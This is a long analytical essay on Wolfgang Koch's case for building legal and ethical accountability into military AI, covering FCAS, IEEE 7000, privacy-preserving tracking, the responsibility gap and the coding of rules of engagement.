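# Wolfgang Koch's arguments for ethically aligned design and engineering of military AI

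## Wolfgang Koch, the Future Combat Air System and the IEEE's ethics guidance

Wolfgang Koch, a German physicist and defence researcher, argues that the ethical and legal demands on military AI must be engineering requirements from the start of a weapons project. He believes a soldier can answer for what a weapon does only if its engineers built it so that the soldier can understand and control it.

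Koch developed the argument mostly through one project, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme for a crewed fighter, drones and a data network linking them. France and Germany gave up the joint fighter in June 2026. Koch looked partly to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for a method. The IEEE, a professional association that publishes technical standards, has issued guidance on building human values into automated systems.

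### Koch and information fusion

Koch holds a doctorate in theoretical physics from RWTH Aachen and teaches computer science at the University of Bonn, according to a biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. He is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a defence research institute outside Bonn, and a Fellow of the IEEE. He also helped to start and co-chairs the FCAS working group, which Airbus and FKIE founded in 2019 as an expert panel on the responsible use of new technologies.

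Koch writes as an insider. In a June 2026 interview with Dickmann for the automotive trade publication DVN, he said that researchers who leave FKIE go mainly to the institute's cooperation partners Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz, which are all defence suppliers.

Koch's technical field is information fusion, which combines data from many sensors and other sources into one picture of a situation. The term originated in US defence circles in 1984, according to the University of Bonn's *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?*, and one of FKIE's early problems was how to network separate radars to produce a single air picture.

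*On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, a 2020 paper by Koch, gives a civilian example, an experimental system for spotting someone who carries material for a "dirty bomb" (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive matter) through a crowded railway station. A gamma-ray detector hidden in a wall can register nearby radioactive material and identify its type, but it cannot show who is carrying it. A camera tracks where people walk, and software compares each person's path with the rise and fall of the readings at several detectors. As more detectors report, fewer paths match the readings, until only one person's does.

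Koch wanted the system to do this without identifying everybody else, and he found a way to write that wish into the mathematics. Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the positions and movements of the people in the hall, and Z for the sensor data. The tracking model must satisfy

ℓ(x₁, x₂, …; Z) = ℓ(x₂, x₁, …; Z)

for any swap of any two people, where ℓ is the likelihood of the data given those movements. In plain terms, the data fit equally well whoever is who, so the tracker holds no information about identity. Operators collect biometric data only after the software has tied the radiation to one person. Koch calls the principle "Indistinguishability of the Uninvolved" and thinks that authorities could certify systems against it. It does rest on an assumption, which is that the sensor data themselves reveal no identities. A station that kept recognisable faces on file would undo it. Still, this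 is about as clean a case as one could ask for of a moral demand turned into something an engineer can test. Bystander privacy happens to translate well into an equation, and many of the demands people make of weapons will not.

Koch uses "AI" broadly throughout his writing, to cover both neural networks and model-based algorithms. Engineers train neural networks on large amounts of data. For model-based algorithms, they write down what they already know about, say, how an aircraft moves, and the software uses that knowledge to draw inferences under uncertainty. Much of this second kind is statistical tracking that predates the current wave of AI by decades. Koch told Dickmann that FKIE combines both kinds, and that a shortage of training data is a particular problem in defence.

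### The Future Combat Air System

The French president Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined later. The plan centred on a new crewed jet accompanied by "remote carriers", drones that would protect the pilot and draw off attackers, or fly far ahead to scout and strike targets. A "combat cloud" would link all of these to one another and to older aircraft such as the Eurofighter, giving everyone on a mission the same information in real time. According to a March 2019 concept paper for the working group, which appeared alongside Koch in the German-language article *FCAS*, the French company Dassault led on the fighter, and Airbus led on the drones, the overall architecture and the cloud.

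In the Future Combat Air System, AI would be used mostly in the cloud and the drones. In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022) wrote that some machines would merge incoming data into a picture that a commander can grasp, which he calls cognitive assistance. Others would turn a commander's decision into long chains of commands to sensors, aircraft and weapons, which he calls volitive assistance, from the Latin for "will". One mission planners had in mind was the destruction of enemy air defences. Remote carriers with cameras and radio-intercept equipment would fly ahead and collect data on the positions of enemy vehicles. Software would then highlight likely targets on an operator's screen, with the vehicle type and a level of certainty. The speed of this process would leave less time for human decisions, which Koch names as one of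 the main difficulties.

The 2019 concept paper repeated a line from the German defence ministry's 2016 aviation strategy that weapons may be used only under human control. A few paragraphs later, it added that designers might have to adjust a weapon's degree of autonomy to the threat and to human reaction times. These two commitments are in tension, and much of what Koch proposes is meant to satisfy both.

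Two terms come up constantly in that attempt. "Meaningful human control" is the requirement that people keep real, informed control over the use of force. The phrase is popular partly because it is loose. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for a United Nations expert meeting on autonomous weapons, Moyes (2016) noted that different actors had adopted the phrase and used it in different ways. Koch accepts it but wants it to mean something broader than a person approving every shot. "Rules of engagement" are binding rules on when and how armed forces may use force in a particular operation. They apply the law of armed conflict, along with political and military limits, to that operation and leave tactics to the commander.

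### The end of the joint fighter

On 8 June 2026, two German officials said that Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had agreed to scrap the jet (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, Reuters). Airbus and Dassault had fought for years over leadership and intellectual property in the €100 billion project, and France and Germany wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Nothing in these accounts suggests that ethics or AI contributed to the failure.

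The future of the rest of FCAS is less certain. A European source told Rinke that the two governments were moving towards keeping the FCAS name for the combat cloud and the other systems outside the fighter, a compromise that Rinke described as mainly symbolic. In *After FCAS* (2026), an October policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS, Björn Fägersten reports that officials had already discussed in the spring of 2026 whether the cloud could continue without the jet. He thinks a shared digital backbone may be Europe's best opportunity in this field. Neither account describes a funded plan. The existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026, and *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) describes German and Spanish firms lobbying their governments to keep paying for the work.

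Germany has been looking for another fighter. In June the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, named three possibilities: buying American F-35s, joining the British, Italian and Japanese Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), or backing a new project under Airbus. By October a paper from his ministry reportedly favoured building with Sweden and Spain over joining the British (Linnemann, 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*), although Pistorius had often spoken warmly of a British partnership.

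On 17 November, Linnemann (2026) reported in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* that the search was still open and that Pistorius meant to choose a direction by the end of March 2027. The options had narrowed to GCAP or a new European project, probably with Spain and possibly with the Swedish manufacturer Saab. The Financial Times had reported that Italy's defence minister would accept Germany into GCAP only as an observer, with no role in design, but the Italian government had denied this. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, while a new German or German-Swedish aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s.

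The loss of the FCAS airframe has a limited effect on Koch's proposals, because his demands concern sensors, displays, target identification and the checking of rules, and would also apply to a GCAP jet or a drone flying alone. The loss of FCAS as a test is more serious, because this large programme was to have shown whether engineers would follow such demands when schedules and budgets got tight.

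### Ethically Aligned Design and IEEE 7000

The IEEE released two public drafts of its guidance before publishing the first full edition in 2019. *EADv2 Feedback*, the IEEE's collection of public comments, records that the first draft came out in December 2016, after work by more than 100 specialists, and the second in December 2017.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* advises engineers, companies and governments but has no binding force of its own. Its eight general principles ask the makers of autonomous and intelligent systems to respect human rights, treat human well-being as a primary measure of success, give people control over their own data and show that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. The basis of any decision should always be discoverable, and the system should provide an unambiguous rationale for it. Makers should also guard against misuse and specify what knowledge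 and skill an operator needs.

Some of these fit a weapon well enough, since any air force would want evidence of effectiveness and trained operators. A discoverable basis for each decision is harder to provide, because Koch himself describes neural networks as black boxes that give correlations but no reasons. Well-being is an odd measure of success for a system whose purpose is to destroy things, unless one counts the people it protects or spares.

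Principles like these give a design team little practical guidance. In the second draft of its guidance, the IEEE therefore pressed organisations to adopt what *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design* called a "value-based design methodology". IEEE 7000, drafted as P7000 under the title "Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns During System Design", is a standard process of that kind. As Koch summarised it in 2020, a team first elicits the values at stake, then works out what each one means, ranks them, and designs the system to respect them. The process runs from the start of a project through analysis and design.

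At the railway station, the team might start by asking travellers, station staff and police what they care about, and hear "safety" and "privacy". It defines privacy to mean that nobody should learn who a traveller is without grounds for suspicion. It then ranks the two values and decides that safety takes priority once the gamma readings point to one person. From these decisions the team derives requirements that an engineer can build and an inspector can check, for instance that the tracker must treat people as interchangeable and that the system must store no biometric data before an alarm. The process can't guarantee that the team asked the right people, and a ranking that suits the police may not suit the travellers. Koch respects the intention behind the process but would rather start from law than from values.

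### What the IEEE has said about weapons

The first draft of the guidance, from 2016, had a chapter on weapons in which IEEE recommended that technical organisations accept meaningful human control of weapons as a benefit to society. The chapter noted that "in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who must approve an attack, leaves open how long an approval lasts. If a weapon requests permission to fire and the operator grants it within a second, little will have changed. After several minutes, the target may have moved or a civilian may have arrived.

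They also wanted logs showing who authorised what, and tamper-proof storage for the authorisation signals. They said the hardware that enforces human approval should not be physically separate from the hardware that runs the weapon, because anyone could then easily modify the weapon to make it fully autonomous. These proposals are much closer to Koch's thinking than the eight principles are.

The chapter also proposed that professional codes of conduct should govern an engineer's choice to work on technologies deemed threatening to humanity, especially autonomous weapons. Koch set that question aside at the start of his 2020 paper, writing that research on information fusion does not consider whether defence systems should be developed, or with what capabilities. He asks how to build them responsibly once someone else has made that decision.

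The 2019 edition has no weapons chapter. The IEEE explained in its acknowledgements that the committee's text, like those of two other committees, had missed the edition "for timing reasons" and might appear later. In the executive summary, the IEEE asks governments and industry to identify decisions that they should never delegate to such systems, but it doesn't list any. Koch is therefore relying on general guidance when he cites the 2019 edition in support of work on armed drones and combat aircraft. The IEEE's most detailed early thinking on weapons is in a draft.

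The IEEE later addressed defence in separate documents. Its white paper *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) covers human responsibility throughout the life of a military system. It builds on Ethically Aligned Design and on a 2021 document about autonomous weapons written by an independent group under the IEEE's auspices.

IEEE 7000 looks like a general standard too. Nothing in the process as Koch outlines it is specific to weapons, and he describes its aim as more value and less harm for people "in IT-rich environments", a phrase that seems to fit offices and phones better than air combat. Defence researchers have still used it. In their 2023 study *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky applied the finished standard to GhostPlay, a project on AI for fast military decisions, funded by a research centre of the German armed forces. (Innere Führung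 is those forces' doctrine of leadership and civic conduct.) Hofstetter was in charge of values on the project, so the study is an insider's account.

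## Koch's argument that responsibility must be engineered into weapons

Koch's case for ethical engineering starts with people. He set it out in his 2020 paper on information fusion, and again in the 2022 paper with combat aircraft in mind. He didn't number the steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Only a person can be responsible. A machine can fail, but it can't act well or badly in the moral sense.
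2. To act responsibly, a person needs a true picture of the situation and the power to carry out a decision.
3. In combat "at machine speed", both depend on algorithms, because there is too much data and too little time for unaided people.
4. The design of those algorithms therefore settles whether anyone can use the weapon responsibly.
5. Using technology that nobody can control is "immoral per se".
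6. Engineers must therefore treat control and personal accountability as requirements from the first day of a project.

Koch considers a picture true if it matches the actual situation. It must also show its own gaps, because a commander who doesn't know what the sensors missed can't judge the risk of firing. In 2020 he was blunt about how hard this is, calling neural networks "greedy, brittle, and opaque". A tiny, deliberate change to a photograph can make a well-trained network mistake a panda for a gibbon, and an enemy could deceive a targeting system in the same way. He therefore wants model-based algorithms, whose workings engineers can follow, to enclose and constrain the neural networks.

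Koch treats combat at machine speed as something that opponents impose on democracies. This is largely true, but a sceptic might object that governments also partly choose it, since each one that buys a faster system gives its rivals a reason to buy one too.

Good design can't guarantee responsible use, because an operator with an excellent display may still click through every warning. Koch recognizes this and warns of users who submit to the machine and refuse to bear responsibility. The claim that design "settles" the matter is therefore also too strong, but his conclusion requires only that bad design can make responsible use impossible.

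Koch's argument absolutely prohibits only uncontrollable technology, so the definition of control matters a lot. He lists properties that a certifying authority should verify but sets no threshold for any of them. They include predictable behaviour and "graceful degradation", meaning that a damaged system gets worse gradually instead of collapsing.

### Who answers, for whom and to whom

Koch takes the word "responsibility" back to the courtroom, where a person has to respond to a judge. From this he gets three questions.

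Koch asks three questions about responsibility. The first is who bears it, and he answers that researchers, developers, certifiers and mission planners share it with the operator. The second is for whom they bear it. This forward-looking responsibility consists of care and trust, and it covers a soldier's own side, opposing combatants and civilians. Animals and cultural heritage count only through their connection to people. The third is to whom they must justify what they have done. In 2020 Koch named God, conscience, superiors and the courts as the authorities who judge this.

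A commander who sends drones ahead to find enemy radars, for example, shares responsibility with the engineers who tuned the recognition software. She is responsible for her pilots and for the families who live next to the radar site, and she may later have to explain her actions to a court. Koch insists that she must also accept this responsibility freely. He considers liability for damage insufficient because he thinks armed forces hold together in combat only if their members are willing to answer for what they do.

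Koch bases this argument on the view that people have reason and free will, and that each person is "somebody" while a machine is always "something". He takes from Aristotle the idea that an artificial thing gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while a living being carries its purpose within itself. He rules out any theory that treats people as stimulus-response machines, and he rejects the transhumanist hope of replacing them with supposedly unbiased AI. In *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the closing essay of a book on the German armed forces and digital technology, he adds that AI becomes dangerous only through "natural stupidity", by which he means people refusing to take personal responsibility.

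The engineering requirements don't depend on all of this philosophy. Someone who doubts free will can still accept that only people can stand trial, and would arrive at much the same list. The philosophy does rule out the tempting option of declaring the machine itself responsible. It also draws on religious beliefs that many soldiers may not share. In an essay on ethical concerns about information fusion, Koch (2024) asked, without answering, how the Christian view of humanity held by the founders of Germany's post-war forces can be passed on to a force in which more than half belong to no denomination.

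### Superior technology as a condition of ethics

In a 2024 interview with Ansgar Rieks, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy chief of the German air force, Koch said that anyone who wants to act ethically needs superior technologies, and that those who do without them give up the ability to act in an ethically responsible way (Ethics and Armed Forces' *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*). Rieks agreed. He argued that a better picture of the battlefield and more accurate weapons let soldiers keep to ethical criteria more closely than they could in the past. He also thinks that AI is what allows a person to stay in the loop, contrary to the familiar objection that people can't keep pace with AI and so must do without it if they want a person in the loop.

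Koch's claim is partly right, since a pilot who can't tell a missile launcher from a lorry can't choose to spare the lorry driver. But "superior" means better than the opponent's, and the duty to tell soldiers from civilians doesn't depend on what the opponent owns. Taken literally, the claim implies that the weaker side in a war can't fight responsibly, and Koch doesn't seem to believe that. "Adequate" would be a better word, and he uses it in his closing essay, where he writes with respect of the Ukrainians, who defend themselves with equipment that is technically adequate but inferior in quantity.

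Rieks also undercuts the claim. He said that if Germany banned AI, he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely and would lose every conflict. This is a serious argument for buying AI, but it assumes a soldier can act responsibly without the technology.

Jutta Weber, a German AI expert, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, published in August 2026, she considers ethical use of autonomous weapons hardly possible. She warns that algorithms represent a complex reality poorly, yet are used to make life-and-death decisions. She wants clear limits on their use.

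Koch conceded in 2020 that sensor data are never complete and that fusion software almost always shows some things that don't exist or misses some that do. He argues that software with a sound statistical model of its own errors can still support a good decision on bad data, often faster and more precisely than a person could. This is convincing for locating a vehicle, but much less so for determining whether a man standing beside it is its driver, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. A model of sensor noise can't distinguish between these cases because they differ in what the man is doing there and what he intends.

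Koch told Ethics and Armed Forces that he had long expected algorithms to clear the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but that the war in Ukraine had surprised him. He concluded that responsible design had become urgent, though Weber could cite the same war in support of her position. Koch still maintains that drones can put civilians at considerably less risk than other weapons do, but he gives no casualty figures, and the claim is hard to accept without them. Weber's objection is to weapons that make decisions themselves, so it does not apply to much of what Koch proposes, which is meant to help a person decide.

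### Law before values

Koch's second major commitment is that engineers should begin with legal norms, whereas IEEE 7000 begins with values. In 2020 he traced the IEEE's approach to the philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann and objected to it on political grounds. He argued that a free society requires its members to obey the law but does not require them to share the values behind it. He added that talk of "community values" can even be dangerous, because it tends to weaken the law in favour of "a dictatorship of beliefs".

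The objection has more force for weapons than for most products. A team designing a phone app may reasonably rank convenience above privacy, but a weapons team that ranks mission success above the protection of civilians may have designed something unlawful. Koch calls the law an ethical minimum and wants companies to add codes of conduct that bind their whole supply chain, with contract termination, damages and penalties for those who break them.

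Three years later, Koch seemed to have warmed to the method. His March 2023 talk, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, presented ten principles of value-based engineering and included slides by Sarah Spiekermann, who has written on the method. His slides did not repeat the objection from 2020. The seventh principle removes much of what had worried him, because it makes laws and international agreements the outer boundary and forbids an organisation from ranking its own values above them.

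Koch states the order of priority more clearly in his July 2024 essay. He puts international law and the rules of engagement first, because soldiers must comply with them in any case. He puts consequences second, counting mission success as a moral good, and the soldier's virtues third. So he had come to accept value-based engineering by 2023 while still giving law priority.

Nothing he has said since suggests a change. In November 2025 he spoke at PMRExpo, a trade fair, on "Accountability as a design principle for defence technology systems". The title resembles that of his essay in a collection by Färber, Singer and colleagues (2022). In June 2026 he told Dickmann that a legal framework can enable the use of AI whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance, as long as responsibilities are clearly defined. He added that a major German drone programme had failed because of approval and certification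 problems, and that developers must consider approval and certification from the outset. He didn't mention values, though he had little reason to in an interview about technical approval.

A drawback of starting from law is that it only partly settles the most disputed question, how much control a person must keep. The research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) concluded in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), completed on 6 November, that autonomous weapons do not violate international law as such. No treaty regulates them specifically.

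### Accountability without a human in the loop

Koch's position on human control is looser than the official language, including that of his own organisation. The president of Fraunhofer, the research society to which FKIE belongs, promised full human control at all times. Koch regards "accountable responsibility" as more fundamental than having a human in the loop, or "on the loop", where the person only supervises and can step in. He wrote in 2020 that using fully automated "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target) may be justifiable and even necessary in certain well-defined situations.

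German official documents said that operators of unmanned aircraft must be able to intervene immediately at all times. Koch called such wording "misleading" in a 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. In 2022 he added that the design of the whole system must guarantee that "a distinct 'somebody'" is always responsible.

Control usually means what a person can do while an attack is under way, but a person can also be accountable for something he could no longer stop. Koch's example is a frigate under attack from missiles that skim the waves. The crew sees them so late that the ship's defences have to assess the threat and assign weapons automatically. But the commander chose to switch that system on, which he wouldn't do while sailing into Kiel during its annual maritime festival, and other people set its parameters long before. Koch places responsibility on the people who use, build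 and design the system, never on the machine.

One could call this human control if control includes the decision to switch a system on, but it is hard to call it full control at all times.

#### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous aircraft that learns from experience bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can say they warned that it might act unpredictably. The commander can say that his orders did not determine its choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly answer for it.

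Koch's best reply to Sparrow is the example of the frigate. In his 2024 essay, Koch made the same point more generally, arguing that people "beyond the operator in the cockpit" must consciously decide to use an automatic system, decide on its technical design, and take responsibility for both. This works for the frigate because the commander knows quite well that his defences will shoot at fast objects coming in low over the sea. Sparrow's argument is about machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee, and Koch's own rule against uncontrollable technology leads to the same verdict on those machines. The two disagree less about the principle than about which weapons it covers.

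Koch's position on restraining AI with rules has become less clear. In 2021 he recommended "AI in the Box", which uses model-based reasoning to restrain neural networks. In the 2024 interview he recalled how an AI had beaten a master of the board game Go with a move nobody expected, and said a box of rules would have prevented the victory. He thought that with swarms of drones, "you have to let the AI off the leash". Rieks replied that the box was still needed, since he sees no other way to certify such a system. A swarm that commanders value for its surprising moves is uncomfortably similar to Sparrow's aircraft. Koch would have to say which decisions the rules must still govern, and the choice of whom to attack seems the obvious one.

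It is also unclear who the "distinct somebody" is if the user, the builder and the designer are all responsible. Rieks said he knew of aviation incidents where it was extremely difficult to pin responsibility on a single point, and that aviation deals with this by making aircraft very reliable and insuring the remaining risk. Insurance pays the victims, but it is the kind of legal liability that Koch considers insufficient. His position requires a list, drawn up before the mission, of who answers for which decision.

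#### Human dignity

The theologian Ellen Ueberschär objects on different grounds in *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, an essay for the FCAS working group. She writes that being killed by an algorithm is the ultimate degradation of a human being. In her view, AI-controlled weapons blur the line between person and thing and open the way to monstrous war crimes for which nobody can assign guilt. She welcomes attempts to build ethics into software but doubts that engineers can build in respect for human dignity. She concludes that armed forces must not use the technology as long as nobody can seriously guarantee meaningful human control in every process.

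She and Koch agree more than this suggests. He makes the same distinction between persons and things, and he quoted her approvingly in 2021 and 2022. He replies that an algorithm never kills on its own account, because a person has always chosen to delegate the decision. He also holds that the opponent's dignity limits what soldiers may do, since the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity covers hostile soldiers too. He expects some benefit from distance, because troops who rarely meet their opponents face to face are unlikely to turn into a vengeful mob.

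Koch's best answer is probably one he gave in 2020, when he placed armed drones in a line of weapons that runs from the slingshot through artillery to the cruise missile. An artillery shell also cannot perceive the person it kills. He suggested that much of the unease about drones is really unease about military force.

But a gunner aimed the shell at somebody or something. When software selects a human target, no one may have considered that person at all, and Ueberschär finds this degrading. The frigate example doesn't help Koch here, because the ship's defences fire at missiles, which have no dignity to violate. He would need an example of an automatic system attacking people, and he doesn't offer one.

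#### The Bundestag criteria and the UN talks

Bundestag researchers list five criteria for judging when a person's involvement amounts to real control over the use of force: information about and understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of stepping in, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility.

Koch can accept most of these requirements as they stand, since he also asks for trained users, predictable behaviour and a responsible person. Monitoring and intervention are harder for him, because a fully automatic defence leaves the operator almost no time for either. In his 2024 essay, he still requires that an operator be able to overrule the system, even where combat decisions are automatic. He also asks whether armed forces should replace today's "fire-and-forget" missiles, which nobody can call back, with weapons that a person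 controls until impact. This would give many air forces more control than they have now.

The researchers accept that people can weigh some legal questions in advance, as Koch proposes. They see ethical and legal problems with decisions that depend on the situation at the moment of attack. There may be few such decisions on the frigate, but there would be many in a town, where an override that lasts half a second would not meet the demand for effective intervention. The two-tier approach under discussion at the United Nations makes a similar distinction. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the others by type of target, area and duration.

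Fersen (2026) reported in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording. The text went to a review conference in November, which the Bundestag researchers thought was unlikely to produce a binding protocol. On 17 November, Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or agree on a convention regulating AI in weapons.

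## Design choices meant to keep a person accountable

In *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion*, Koch (2023) asked engineers to guarantee that the people in charge always keep the upper hand in information, decisions and the actions open to them. Nobody could literally guarantee this, because the frigate's crew already has no time to decide anything about an incoming missile. The measures he proposes are more modest, and they should at least leave somebody who knew what he was approving and can explain it afterwards.

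### Enclosed networks, visible gaps and corrupted data

Koch wants engineers to enclose neural networks in model-based algorithms. On a drone, a network might label a shape in the video as an air-defence vehicle. A tracking algorithm would then check that label against engineers' written assumptions about vehicles and terrain, and discard a "vehicle" that jumps 300 metres between two frames. A certifier can read the assumptions in this outer layer, and an investigator can later ask an engineer to justify them. But the outer layer catches only mistakes that violate its assumptions. If the network mistakes a delivery lorry for a missile launcher on a lorry chassis, the tracker will miss the error because the lorry moves as the launcher would. In 2020 Koch called combining the two kinds of algorithm into explainable AI an unsolved problem.

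Koch also wants the display to show what the sensors have missed. A hillside that no sensor has covered should look different from one that a sensor has found empty, so that a commander who fires on the unobserved hillside can't later claim he thought it was empty. The display should also make the commander feel that the symbols stand for something real. However, it can only show gaps that the software models, and a network that an opponent has fooled may still assign high confidence to its output.

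Koch proposes "Artificial Self-criticism", software that detects faults and deception in its own inputs and compensates for them. He lists dangers including captured sensors, programming errors and "data incest", in which one observation reaches the fusion software by two routes and is counted twice. If one drone passes a sighting to another and both report it, the commander may see two confirmations where there is only one. Detecting corrupted data matters for accountability because a commander shouldn't have to answer for a picture that somebody else falsified.

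An opponent may still avoid detection by feeding in data that look statistically normal, or by using much older tricks that corrupt no data, such as covering a launcher with a tarpaulin. Airbus engineers Azzano, Boria and colleagues warned in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* that "fairly traditional" deception can mislead high-performance algorithms.

### Indistinguishability of the uninvolved

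Koch's system for finding radioactive material in a railway station comes with a much firmer guarantee. It starts from sensor data that fit equally well whichever way one numbers the people in the hall. Under fairly general assumptions, Koch shows, the same symmetry carries over to the probability density p, which describes everything the system has inferred about where people are and how they are moving:

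p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Z) = p(x_σ(1), x_σ(2), …, x_σ(n) | Z)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the positions and movements of n people, Z is all the sensor data so far, and σ is any reshuffling of the numbers 1 to n. By Bayes' rule, p is proportional to the likelihood of the data multiplied by the probability the system assigned beforehand. If the system began with no information about who was who, and assumes that everybody moves in the same general way, a reshuffle changes neither factor, so p stays the same.

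Suppose two people are in the hall, one at the kiosk and one at the stairs, and the cameras see both clearly. The system must assign a probability of one half to "person 1 is at the kiosk and person 2 is at the stairs" and one half to the reverse. It can still state exactly where people are standing, but it gives each person a 50% chance of being at either place, so an operator can't use these probabilities to follow a particular individual.

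Then a gamma-ray detector near the stairs registers a source. The readings fit the path to the stairs but not the one to the kiosk. That is a reason to treat the path to the stairs differently, and operators may identify the person at the end of it. If a hundred other people were in the hall, they would stay anonymous, because one could still swap them with one another without changing anything.

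The idea comes from quantum physics, in which particles of the same kind have no individual identity. Koch's *On indistinguishability and antisymmetry properties in multiple target tracking* (2019) describes indistinguishability as often unavoidable when sensors pick up no individual attributes, and sometimes desirable for "privacy by design". The station tracker treats people as fermions, particles that cannot share a state, much as two people cannot stand on the same spot. This also makes the software less likely to merge the tracks of two people who pass close together.

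The symmetry protects the crowd but does little for a person the system wrongly suspects. For example, a patient just injected with a radioactive tracer for a hospital scan might set off a detector, and somebody still has to decide how good the match must be before the cameras identify her.

Even so, this promise is far easier to keep than a promise of lawful attack. An inspector can check it by swapping labels in a formula, without knowing anything about the people in the station. An engineer can keep it by leaving certain information out of the software. To promise a lawful attack, the engineer would need the software to have more information, all of it accurate, including who is in a vehicle and who will be walking past when the missile lands. Somebody would then have to judge whether the expected harm was justified, which sensors can't measure.

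### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The working group explored this harder problem with the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulation that Airbus commissioned. The user plays the operator of an unmanned aircraft that flies ahead of the main force to look for enemy air defences. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that plays a synthetic video, made in an Airbus pilot-training environment, of military vehicles scattered among civilian infrastructure. Recognition software marks objects it classifies as air-defence systems. The user confirms each detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

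A heatmap beside the video shows which parts of the image most influenced the software's classification. The method, called LIME, hides different combinations of patches in the image and records how the classifier's output changes. A study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), used 1,000 such variations. LIME then fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. If the heatmap highlights a patch of road beside the vehicle, the user has good reason to doubt the classification. The classification may still be wrong when the heatmap highlights the vehicle itself, since the heatmap shows only which parts of the image the software relied on.

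In their March 2023 slides on the demonstrator, *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Grohs point out that many civilian lorries, and many of one's own military lorries, resemble the target vehicles. Crews may also hide the weapons under tarpaulins. A heatmap could highlight the same part of a launcher and of a builder's lorry.

Koch's 2022 plan for the demonstrator was more ambitious. He planned to have users do the task with and without AI support to compare the two. An optional confirmation dialogue would let them enlarge the image, see which sensor had "tipped the scales" and the system's confidence in each sensor, and check the target against the rules of engagement as far as software could do so. This is reflective assistance in practice because the operator has to consider whether the picture is reliable and plausible before acting on it, but it fails if the operator learns to click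 "confirm" without looking.

Osswald and colleagues describe the buttons and heatmaps but mention no comparison without AI, no breakdown by sensor and no rule check. They say they received Airbus's recogniser as a black box, so they needed a method that could explain it from the outside. This is awkward for a project about accountability, because the operator of a real weapon built this way would be answering for a component whose workings his own side's researchers couldn't inspect.

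Koch also noticed in 2022 that only the AI designated targets in this set-up, which he thought people could see as "critical, even unethical". An operator who only judges the AI's suggestions may never look at the vehicles it has missed.

The demonstrator records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no measurements from it, and no results seem to have been published since. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* announced the project with the goal of laying the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS. A demonstrator without data can start a useful discussion, but it can't do much for certification.

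### Turning rules of engagement into code

Koch's normative assistance functions check options against the rules of engagement. Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch divides the rules into those engineers can translate into algorithms and those they can't. A no-fly zone is easy to translate because the software only has to compare a position with a set of coordinates. He thinks a large share of tactical rules are this simple, and that software should handle the simple rules first and leave the complex ones to a person.

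Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying it takes a value judgement, and Koch sees no technical solution to such judgements at present. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying the same radar may be large one day and negligible a few days later. An engineer who made up an exchange rate and coded it would be making the decision himself, months earlier, about people and circumstances he knew nothing about.

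Koch includes the ban on attacking civilians among the rules that engineers can translate, provided they add thresholds. Software might classify a target as a combatant only above a certain probability, and the system could not attack automatically below it. He points to bands already used in military reporting: "possibly" for less than 30%, "likely" for 30–90% and "probable" for more than 90%.

These bands are a poor basis for decisions about killing. The middle one is so wide that a vehicle with a 60% chance of being civilian would count as "likely" hostile. Koch acknowledges a deeper problem, that a threshold "might imply attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable", which corresponds to 98% certainty. Attacks made at exactly 90%, the bottom of his top band, would hit the wrong target ten times in a hundred. Two years earlier, he had explained the same duty as attacking only when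 targets are "fully identified".

One can defend a written threshold for mistaken attacks. Soldiers without software also attack the wrong people, and nobody writes down in advance how often they may do so. A court can at least examine a signed number. But the threshold also means that somebody has approved a rate of errors that would otherwise only be regretted, and it treats every attack alike when the law requires people to consider each one.

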